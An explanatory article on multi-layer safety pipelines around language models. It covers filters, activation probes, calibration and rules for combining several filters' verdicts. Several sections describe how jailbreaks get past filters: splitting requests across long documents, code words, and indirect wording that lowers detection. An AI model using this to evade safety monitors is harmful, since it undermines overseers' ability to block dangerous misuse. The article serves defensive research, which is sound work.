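# Layered defences for language models: combining filters, rate limits and conversation monitoring

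## The parts of a moderation pipeline and the attacker it faces

A moderation pipeline is the set of checks that a provider runs around a language model, covering the request, the answer and the account that sent the request. Companies that sell access to large models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build these pipelines to block a fairly small class of dangerous help, mainly with biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. They also train the models themselves to refuse such requests, but this training is too easy to bypass on its own. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get an answer the training should have prevented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried jailbreaks that they had kept out of their filters' training data. Adding the filters raised the share of attempts refused from 14% to more than 95%.

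A filter here is a component that reads text or model state and returns a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Real pipelines contain several filters at different points.

### The route of one request

Every request comes from an account, so the provider can check the account before any filter reads the request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline for a hypothetical developer, including an identity check meant to make it hard for banned users to return under another name. A rate limit, which caps an account's requests or flagged requests over a given period, belongs at the same point. The account check gives the provider information that the text of a new request doesn't contain, such as whether the customer triggered filters last month or whether the provider has vetted the laboratory that employs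 them.

Providers use that history to set how strict the later checks are. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitors for those accounts take in more context. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a scheme in which Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from certain filters while continuing to monitor their use.

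An input filter then checks the prompt before the model produces anything. Blocking at this stage uses the least computing time, because the model hasn't started an answer, and it prevents any harmful text from being written. But a prompt shows only what someone asks for, and a dangerous question can be split into pieces within a long, mostly innocent document. The provider can also let a prompt through but steer the response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can do this by adding instructions to the model's prompt when a filter's score suggests an attempt to write spam or malware.

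The model comes next and may refuse. If it answers, it generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and most products stream the tokens to the user as they appear. A filter that works during generation therefore has to judge unfinished text. The output filter that Sharma's team built rescored the answer at every token and cut the stream once the score passed a set level. Nobody can take back what the user has already received, so the code that cuts the stream matters as much as the filter. One report from the team's testers looked at first like a complete break of the system, but the cause was an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

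OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a gentler mechanism for higher-risk uses. Activation probes run throughout generation. These filters use very little compute and read the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text, which gives them information that no text filter has. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets the stream resume.

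Once the model has written all or much of an answer, an exchange classifier can read it together with the request that produced it. An answer full of agreed code words may look like cookery unless it is read with the request that set up the code. Slower, more careful models can also be used at this stage. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A specially trained reasoning model then classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

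By this point one exchange may have several scores, and the aggregator combines them into a single decision to deliver or block. It is the only part of the pipeline that receives all the scores, but it doesn't process the text, so it can't catch anything that every filter missed.

Either way, the provider can log the exchange and its scores, as far as privacy and retention rules allow. The log makes slower checks possible. Anthropic runs offline monitors, which perform better than its live filters because they can use more time and computing power. They run too late to stop the answer they check, but they let the company estimate how often its live filters fail.

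A conversation monitor carries a risk score from turn to turn and judges the conversation as a whole, because harm can lie in the sequence of messages. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is typically clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. Anthropic looks for patterns across interactions by summarising individual interactions and examining the summaries together. This helps it find things like automated influence operations, where each message may look ordinary.

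The last part is the account sanction, which acts on future requests, whereas the earlier parts act on the current one. In Clymer and colleagues' pipeline, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones lead to a warning and then a ban. If the logged incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The sanction also changes what the account check finds the next time it runs.

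### Error rates when harm is rare

A filter gives each exchange a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which an exchange counts as flagged. The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags (the rest is its miss rate), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a provider can reach any detection rate if it accepts enough false alarms. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, and it depends on the traffic rather than the filter. Together with the other two rates, it determines how likely a flagged exchange is to be harmful.

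Take a provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic. Its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. The filter flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Of some 10,095 flags, then, 95 are right: a little under 1%. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$,

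$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When harm is this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on the false-positive rate, so better detection hardly helps. Even if a filter missed nothing, only 100 of its 10,100 flagged exchanges would be harmful, still about 1%. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, the figure would rise only to about 9%.

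A rate of 0.1% is also close to what working systems achieve. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that their filters flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The earlier system of Sharma and colleagues had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. These figures include correct flags, but harm is so rare that they nearly equal the false-positive rates. At 0.05%, the provider in the example would see 5,000 flags a day, of which at most 100, or 2%, could be correct.

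Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. Most products can tolerate losing one answer in 2,000, but 5,000 bans a day, or 5,000 cases for a human reviewer, would be harder to accept. This is one reason to let a single flag block an answer but require more evidence before acting against an account. The average also hides differences between users, since a biologist may trigger a filter every week that most users never notice. In a test for Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), researchers retrained a filter on variations of known jailbreaks, and its false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

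Providers want several sources of evidence for this reason. Suppose a second filter has the same error rates as the first, the two err independently, and the pipeline acts only when both flag an exchange. It then acts on about 90 harmful exchanges and 10 harmless ones a day, so nine in ten of its flags are now correct, but it misses 10 harmful exchanges a day instead of 5. This improvement depends largely on the errors being independent, and a second filter that reads the same text will probably flag the same biologist by mistake. Evidence of another kind, such as the account's history, the course of the conversation or the model's activations, is more likely to distinguish the biologist from the attacker.

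### What the attacker sees and what runs short

All these rates come from samples of traffic that does not react to the filter. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence behaves and changes the next attempt accordingly.

Such an attacker sees little of the pipeline. They can see whether an answer arrives, and it may be late or pause briefly if the pipeline sends suspicious exchanges to a slower check. Their account may later stop working. Providers take care to hide the scores, the thresholds and which filter caused a block. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of its safeguards report and withholds details that could help attackers. Each attempt therefore reveals little, and the attacker needs many attempts to learn how the defence works. This helps the provider, because blocked attempts can also be logged and used as evidence, provided that the provider can tell they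 came from the same person.

Attempts take time, and they may also use up accounts, money and patience. Clymer and colleagues build their example around a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. In their model, a ban adds the hours needed to get another account but does not end the project, so it deters the novice only if the total becomes more time than they are willing to spend. A novice may also be able to buy skill. Anthropic offers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, close to that novice's whole budget, which gives some idea of the prices a provider has to outbid.

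Modelling the attacker as a novice suits some dangers better than others. For cyberattacks, OpenAI also considers well-resourced groups, who may take over a trusted customer's account or split a harmful task into permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. The need for money and skill hinders these groups much less.

One answer that gets past the safeguards is seldom enough for any of these people. Anthropic expects that a non-expert who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI likewise worries less about a single response that gets past one layer than about repeated, tailored troubleshooting. They could get that much help from a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable way of asking that gets past the safeguards for most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why this matters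 more than an isolated success. A non-expert cannot check whether an answer is correct and so needs a reliable source, a complex process raises many separate questions, and general knowledge is not enough where the work calls for exact detail. A universal jailbreak can also be shared. Once one skilled person finds it and posts it on a forum, any reader can use it, which is why Anthropic treats publicly known ones as its most important threat.

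Finding a universal jailbreak can take a long time. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its filters, 339 people got past them for the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of the 339 went on to answer all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Clymer and colleagues reserve the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that turns any question, automatically or with trivial effort, into one that gets the same response as unrestricted access. The four fell short of this stricter standard, because the last question took them at least three more hours after they had answered the other seven. They also had help that a real attacker would lack, because a grader told participants how good each answer was. But Anthropic warns that the filters it deployed were smaller and tuned for fewer false positives,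 so they might be less robust.

Both companies acknowledge a drawback of focusing on long projects, which is that a person might extract a good plan in one short session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. OpenAI prioritises reusable attacks but also tracks individual failures that would enable a decisive step.

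### The Swiss cheese picture

Defence in depth means stacking imperfect barriers so that each may stop what the others let through. It is usually illustrated with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Sharma's team apply to their filters. Each layer is a slice, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand passes all three. If the same 10% of attacks defeat every layer, three layers protect no better than one, and an adaptive attacker is looking for exactly those attacks. Designers can reduce this overlap to some extent. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this purpose, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of an activation probe and a text-reading classifier agreed less closely on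 jailbreak attempts than the scores of two text-reading classifiers did.

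## What each filter reads and how its score is calibrated

Text filters built from the same small language model can still catch different things, because each one reads different text at a different moment. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 used one filter for requests and another for answers, and the weaknesses of that split led to the later designs.

### Separate filters for requests and answers

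Sharma and colleagues trained both filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new data.

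The input classifier receives the whole prompt inside a template that describes the task, and it outputs its verdict as the next word. Longer prompts take more compute, and the user has to wait for the verdict before the answer starts, though usually only briefly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing filter, reports median times of 97 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 63 for Llama Guard 3 8B, two openly available filters. The classifier has to predict from the request alone whether the answer will be harmful.

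The output classifier receives only the answer. At every token, a small extra layer on top of the language model turns its internal state into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Earlier computations stay in memory, so the filter doesn't reread the answer each time. The training data has one label $y$ per answer, and the loss compares this label with the prediction after every token:

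$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the answer up to token $T'$, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which grows as the filter puts more probability on the wrong label. The team kept the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, with weight $\lambda$, to stabilise training.

Since a single score above the threshold cuts the stream, the team wanted to base the training loss on the highest probability so far instead of the current one. But then only one token in each answer gives the filter anything to learn from, which makes training unstable. So they began with the per-token probabilities and shifted gradually to the running maximum.

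The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version used filters fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. It produced the 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. To measure each filter's contribution, the team replayed a tenth of the queries from their testing programme against the prototype. With refusal training alone, about 14% of them got harmful answers. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Attackers could not adapt the replayed queries to the defence, so the real gap between one filter and two may be different.

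### Reading the request and the answer together

Because the output classifier did not receive the prompt, Sharma's team trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code or otherwise made the answer impossible to understand without the prompt. This works only if the input classifier recognises such requests.

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past it. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through a long text. To detect the request, the input classifier would have had to put the parts together as the guarded model did. In the other, the attacker had the model answer in agreed code words, as in the earlier cookery example. Each filter could judge the text it read correctly even though the exchange as a whole was harmful.

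Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham's team tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A novice would get poor help from either, but the gap between them suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

An exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. It then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes them, with the prompt still in its context. Cunningham's team used an input classifier for this, with no special training. A request scattered in pieces is often easier to detect once the answer begins, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in its answer. Code words are also easier to spot when the filter has read the request that introduced them.

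The exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized model to read every answer, where the earlier output classifier had used a smaller one. The whole arrangement cost about 50% more than the separate pair of classifiers, but testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. A small classifier may still fail to decode something that the larger guarded model can decode, and it has no access to what the same person asked yesterday or from another account.

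### Activation probes

An activation probe avoids most of this expense by reusing work that the guarded model has already done. While processing a token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at each of its layers. Cunningham's team joined the lists from all layers into one vector $\psi_t$ for token $t$ and computed a weighted sum:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The result $z_t$ is a logit, or log-odds score, where 0 means even odds and higher means more likely harmful. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns $z_t$ into a probability. Probes that used fewer layers let more recorded jailbreaks through.

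A score for every token gives thousands of chances for a false alarm in a long answer. During training, the team therefore replaced each score with the average of the latest 16:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If fifteen of these scores are −4 and one odd word gets +10, the average is about −3.1, still clearly harmless. A harmful passage should score high for many tokens in a row, which raises the average. In the team's tests, a window of about sixteen tokens did better than shorter or longer ones.

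In live use, they switched to an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly earlier scores lose weight in the filter's average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses 0.5 in one of its comparison probes. At that value, the odd word from the example would raise the average from −4 to +3. At 0.12, which averages over roughly the same span as a 16-token window, it would raise the average only to −2.3. A provider that trains with one kind of smoothing and deploys with another should check that the two behave alike.

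The loss deals with a different difficulty. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score them while they are still unfinished. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. If every token counts equally, the harmful label pulls the opening's score up and the harmless label pulls it down, and the probe settles near 50% on text that contains nothing wrong. Cunningham's team gave each position its own weight instead:

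$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is set to 1, so a position with a smoothed score of +3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. In a harmful exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the passage that already scores high, so training barely penalises the probe for giving the opening a low score. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on the highest peak, so training heavily penalises a false alarm anywhere. This matches live streaming, where a false alarm at any point is also serious. Against recorded jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each helped alone, but the combination worked best and also beat the running maximum from 2025.

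The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another solution to the same problem. Its streaming filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream, scores each token with small added layers, which the Qwen team trained on labels for individual tokens. To find where an answer became unsafe, they had several models continue it from each point. They marked the first point from which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline, provided that a judge model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. In use, the filter flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In nearly 86% of test answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. This labelling takes far more work than reweighting a loss, but it produces a filter that anyone can place in front of any model.

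A probe works only inside the model it was trained on, but it adds very little computation. It does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so with $L$ layers of width $d$ it needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham's team estimated this at $2 \times 46 \times 4096$, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. Even if the probe needed twice as many operations as they estimated, the ratio would still be above 10,000.

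On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testing, the probe did better than a small text classifier and nearly as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Long inputs are another weak point. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise cyberattacks, using short requests, and found that existing designs did badly on long ones. Averaging over a whole document dilutes a short harmful passage, while a design that learned which tokens to attend to flagged too many harmless documents. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens worked better. Training on long documents would also have helped, but at more than ten times the training cost. The probes read only users' inputs. The improvements did little against attackers who adapted.

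### From scores to thresholds and probabilities

None of these filters has a natural threshold. The usual method is to run the filter on ordinary conversations and set the threshold at the score that only a chosen fraction of them exceeds. Cunningham's team chose 0.1% on WildChat for their comparisons. Without this step, a filter can look better just because it flags more. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that, run as supplied on one set of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 4 had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and OpenAI's moderation filter had a rate of 2.2%.

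Measuring a rate this low takes a large sample. In a sample of 10,000, 0.1% is ten conversations, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The threshold also gives the intended rate only on traffic like the sample. Cunningham's team set both the older pair of filters and the exchange classifier to 0.1% on WildChat, but on Anthropic's own traffic the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. Much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% since 2025 seems to come from training, thresholds or the way of measuring, because the older design was already down to 0.073%.

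Harmless text that resembles an attack can raise the false-alarm rate much further. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), one threshold flagged 37% of harmless prompts in disguised wording with Llama Guard 3 and 35% with a probe, while the guarded model itself refused only 4.5% of them. To guard against this, Sharma's team searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system within separate false-alarm limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound suspicious. Setting limits for the whole system matters because two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless traffic can together block up to 0.2%.

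A threshold is enough for a yes-or-no decision. Scores from different filters can be added together only if they share a scale, so that a score of 5 means the same thing whichever filter produced it. The natural scale is probability. A filter is calibrated if about 70% of the exchanges it scores at 70% are harmful, and likewise for other scores.

Few filters meet this standard without adjustment. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At $T=9$, a logit of 9, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99%, becomes a logit of 1, or 73%. Temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor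 of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of the decisions, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order and signs.

Four dedicated safety filters in Hu's test were better calibrated than the general models, with an average error of about 0.13 against 0.205, but still far from perfect. Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) warns that providers may have none for the requests that real users send.

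Even a well-fitted calibration gives wrong probabilities when the base rate changes. Half of the items in Hu's benchmark were harmful. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million, harmful exchanges are about 100,000 times rarer than harmless ones. Correcting for this difference means adding the logarithm of the new odds, about −11.5, to every logit. A score of 99.9% on balanced data, which is a logit of 6.9, then becomes −4.6, or about 1%. This agrees with the share of correct flags worked out earlier. When several filters judge the same exchange, the aggregator should make this correction once, not once per filter.

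Raw scores from different filters cannot simply be added. If filter A is calibrated and filter B produces logits nine times too large, one exchange might get +3 from A and −9 from B, while another gets −1 and +4.5. The raw totals are −6 and +3.5, so the second exchange looks far worse. Dividing B's scores by 9 changes the totals to +2 and −0.5, which reverses the order. This correction does not change how B ranks exchanges on its own, so a provider could run an uncalibrated filter for years and discover the problem only when it adds another. Setting both filters to the same false-positive rate would not help, because that aligns only one point on the two scales and leaves the spacing between scores unchanged.

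### Open filters at a fixed false-positive rate

Qwen3Guard is among the strongest openly available filters and comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", which a provider can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught. On a dataset with strict labels, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On one with more permissive labels, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each dataset, which a provider cannot do with live traffic.

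Outside tests are less favourable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91% on public benchmark prompts to 34% on 145 new ones, which suggests that it had partly learned the benchmarks. *Exstill* (2026), whose authors develop rival filters, reports that two Qwen3Guard versions and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard each flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The same comparison still ranked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard first on ordinary accuracy.

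*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared filters at the same false-positive rate, setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions each, from blunt to indirect, with the same aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The filters flagged fewer of the indirect versions, with Qwen3Guard's rate falling from 99% to 40%. Of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4%, Qwen3Guard 26% and gpt-oss-safeguard 55%. Two activation probes flagged 21% and 22%.

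Karne traces this to the filters treating plain wording as a sign of harm. He measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activations change between the indirect and the blunt version of a request. He then added that change to the activations for the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing the text, and the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The probes have much the same weakness because Gemma's internal signal for harm also drops when the wording softens.

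Retraining can correct part of this. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of directness, the model caught 98% of the answered requests but flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data reduced the false alarms, and the model still caught 89% of the answered requests.

All the filters in this test judged only the request. Two graders rated at least one of Gemma's answers harmful for 297 of 344 requests that it refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. An exchange classifier, which also reads the answer, might have caught many of these, but Karne did not test one.

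## How the aggregator weighs several verdicts

A provider that adds an exchange classifier or an activation probe to its request filter will often get conflicting verdicts on the same exchange. The aggregator's rule for resolving them can matter as much as the choice of filters. With the three filters in the example below, the usual rules give detection rates from 43% to 99% and false-positive rates that differ by a factor of about 150,000.

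### The usual rules

The most cautious rule blocks an exchange if any filter flags it. A harmful exchange then gets through only if every filter misses it, but each filter adds false alarms. If the aggregator blocks only when all filters flag, there are almost no false alarms, but an attacker needs to evade only one filter. A k-of-n rule, which blocks when at least k of the n filters flag, includes both of these rules (k = 1 and k = n) and majority voting in between. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) attributes the popularity of counting to its simplicity and to its not requiring knowledge of how good each detector is.

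Counting flags treats them all alike. A weighted sum gives each filter its own weight and compares the total with a threshold. A provider can also use labelled examples to train a combiner, a small model such as a logistic regression or a decision tree that takes all the scores as inputs. It can learn combinations as well as weights, for instance that flags from two filters together mean little when both filters react to the same technical vocabulary.

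Engineers studied these rules, under the name of decision fusion, for radar and sonar decades before chatbot moderation existed. The same few rules still appear in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to combine detections from networks of small sensors. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) review the theory in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. If all the detectors are equally good and err independently, the best rule is to count flags. With many detectors, "any" and "all" are both worse than the best rule. Moderation filters are rarely equally good, though, because providers choose them to check different things at different prices.

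### The best rule for independent filters

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how to combine detectors of unequal quality. The simplest derivation uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about catching as many true cases as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms. Zeng, Ren and Wu (2021), in *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion*, apply the lemma to yes-or-no verdicts like those of a filter with a threshold.

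With $n$ filters there are $2^n$ possible patterns of verdicts, and a rule is simply a list of the patterns that the aggregator blocks. Adding a pattern $u$ to the list raises the detection rate by $P(u \mid \text{harmful})$, the share of harmful exchanges that produce it. It also raises the false-positive rate by $P(u \mid \text{harmless})$. The provider has a fixed allowance of false positives to spend on patterns, so it should start with those that give the most detection per false positive. It ranks them by the likelihood ratio

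$$\Lambda(u) = \frac{P(u \mid \text{harmful})}{P(u \mid \text{harmless})}$$

and works down the list until the allowance runs out. Any other list that uses the same allowance leaves out some pattern with a higher ratio and includes one with a lower ratio. Swapping equal amounts of false positives between the two would catch more harm.

Always blocking the last pattern may exceed what remains of the allowance. In theory, the aggregator then blocks that pattern at random, just often enough to use up the remainder. Few providers would want to explain random blocking to a customer, so in practice they can let that pattern through.

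If the filters err independently, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its verdicts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For filter $i$ with detection rate $d_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$, the total is

$$S = \sum_{i\ \text{flags}} \ln\frac{d_i}{f_i} \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{silent}} \ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i},$$

and the aggregator blocks when $S$ reaches a threshold $t$. Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the verdict is for a harmful exchange than for a harmless one. Flags from a useful filter add to the total and silence subtracts from it. This is the Chair-Varshney rule, which researchers have used well outside radar. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), for example, applies it to warning signs of sepsis in newborn babies.

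The rule requires the filters to be independent only in their errors. Among harmful exchanges, one filter's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless exchanges. The filters will still agree on many exchanges because some exchanges are harmful and others are not.

There are two ways to set the threshold. Chair and Varshney's original version minimises the expected loss from errors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that this requires the designer to know the base rate and the loss from each kind of error. The Neyman-Pearson version requires only a tolerated false-positive rate. This suits a provider better, since it can measure how often it blocks ordinary customers but has no reliable figure for how many of its users are trying to build bioweapons or how much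 harm each of them would do.

### Three filters worked through

Suppose three filters err independently. Filter A has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, B has 80% and 2%, and C has 60% and 0.1%. A flag from A then adds $\ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50$ to the total, one from B adds 3.69 and one from C adds 6.40. The absence of a flag adds −2.29 for A, −1.59 for B and −0.92 for C. The table ranks the eight possible patterns of verdicts by their totals. Each row gives the detection and false-positive rates of a rule that blocks that pattern and all those above it.

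| Filters that flag | Total | Detection | False positives | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 14.6 | 43.2% | 0.00002% | all must flag |
| A and C | 9.3 | 54.0% | 0.001% | both A and C |
| B and C | 7.8 | 58.8% | 0.003% | C and at least one other |
| A and B | 7.3 | 87.6% | 0.023% | two of three |
| C only | 2.5 | 88.8% | 0.12% | C, or both A and B |
| A only | 2.0 | 96.0% | 1.1% | A or C |
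| B only | 0.5 | 99.2% | 3.1% | any flag |
| none | −4.8 | 100% | 100% | block everything |

Every counting rule appears in the table, so each is the best choice for these filters at some threshold. Following a single filter is worse. B alone catches 80% with 2% false positives, while two of three catches 87.6% with 0.023%. C alone also catches less than two of three and has a higher false positive rate.

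C misses more harmful exchanges than A or B, but its flag carries the most weight because that weight depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. Among a million harmless exchanges, A wrongly flags 10,000, B 20,000 and C only 1,000. A flag from C is 600 times as likely on a harmful exchange as on a harmless one, compared with 90 times for A and 40 for B. C's low detection rate makes its silence weak evidence that an exchange is harmless, since it also fails to flag 40% of harmful exchanges. Even if C caught only 30% of harmful exchanges, its flag would still have a weight of 5.70, more than A's.

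A heavily weighted flag doesn't necessarily justify a block by itself. The provider described earlier has 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day. Blocking an exchange when at least two of the three layers flag it would catch about 88 of the harmful ones and block about 2,300 harmless ones. Also letting C block alone would catch about one more harmful exchange a day and block another 9,700 harmless ones. The odds are still about 8,000 to 1 that an exchange flagged only by C is harmless, whereas an exchange flagged by all three has about a 96% probability of being harmful.

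Whether the extra blocks are worth it depends on how many wrongly blocked answers are as bad as one harmful answer that gets through. If that number is 1,000, the threshold based on it is $\ln(100{,}000/1{,}000)$, or 4.6, and two of three is the right rule. At 10,000 the threshold falls to 2.3, so C should be able to block alone. At 100,000 it falls to 0 and any flag should block. Much of the disagreement about aggregation rules probably comes from different estimates of this number.

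The weakest filter also contributes more than its individual rates suggest. Without B, the best fixed rule that keeps false positives within 0.1% is to follow C alone, which catches 60%. With B, requiring at least two of the three filters to flag catches 87.6%. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that combined yes-or-no verdicts can beat the most reliable detector when there are three or more detectors. With only two, the better filter's verdict always shifts the total more than the other's, so the best rule at the better filter's false-positive rate is to follow that filter alone.

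An aggregator can combine two filters more effectively if they pass on more than a yes or no. Thomopoulos and his co-authors added bits that described the quality of each decision, and the combination then performed almost as well as a test with access to all the raw data. A moderation filter can send its whole score. If that score is a logit calibrated on data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, it is the log-likelihood ratio, and the aggregator can add the filters' scores directly.

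Sending scores also avoids a difficult search for the best combination of thresholds and rule. The example kept each filter's threshold fixed, but a provider could adjust them all and choose the rule to match. According to Viswanathan and Varshney, the designer then has to find the best thresholds for every candidate rule and compare the results. There are 168 candidate rules for four filters and 7,581 for five, even counting only rules in which an extra flag never lifts a block.

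### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested this kind of score-based combination on Anthropic's filters. They had a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, a small text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one about a third of that size. For each pair, they took a weighted average of the two logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2.$$

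With $\alpha = 0.5$, this ranks exchanges in the same order as the sum of the two logits, so it is the Chair-Varshney rule for two calibrated, independent scores, with the threshold halved.

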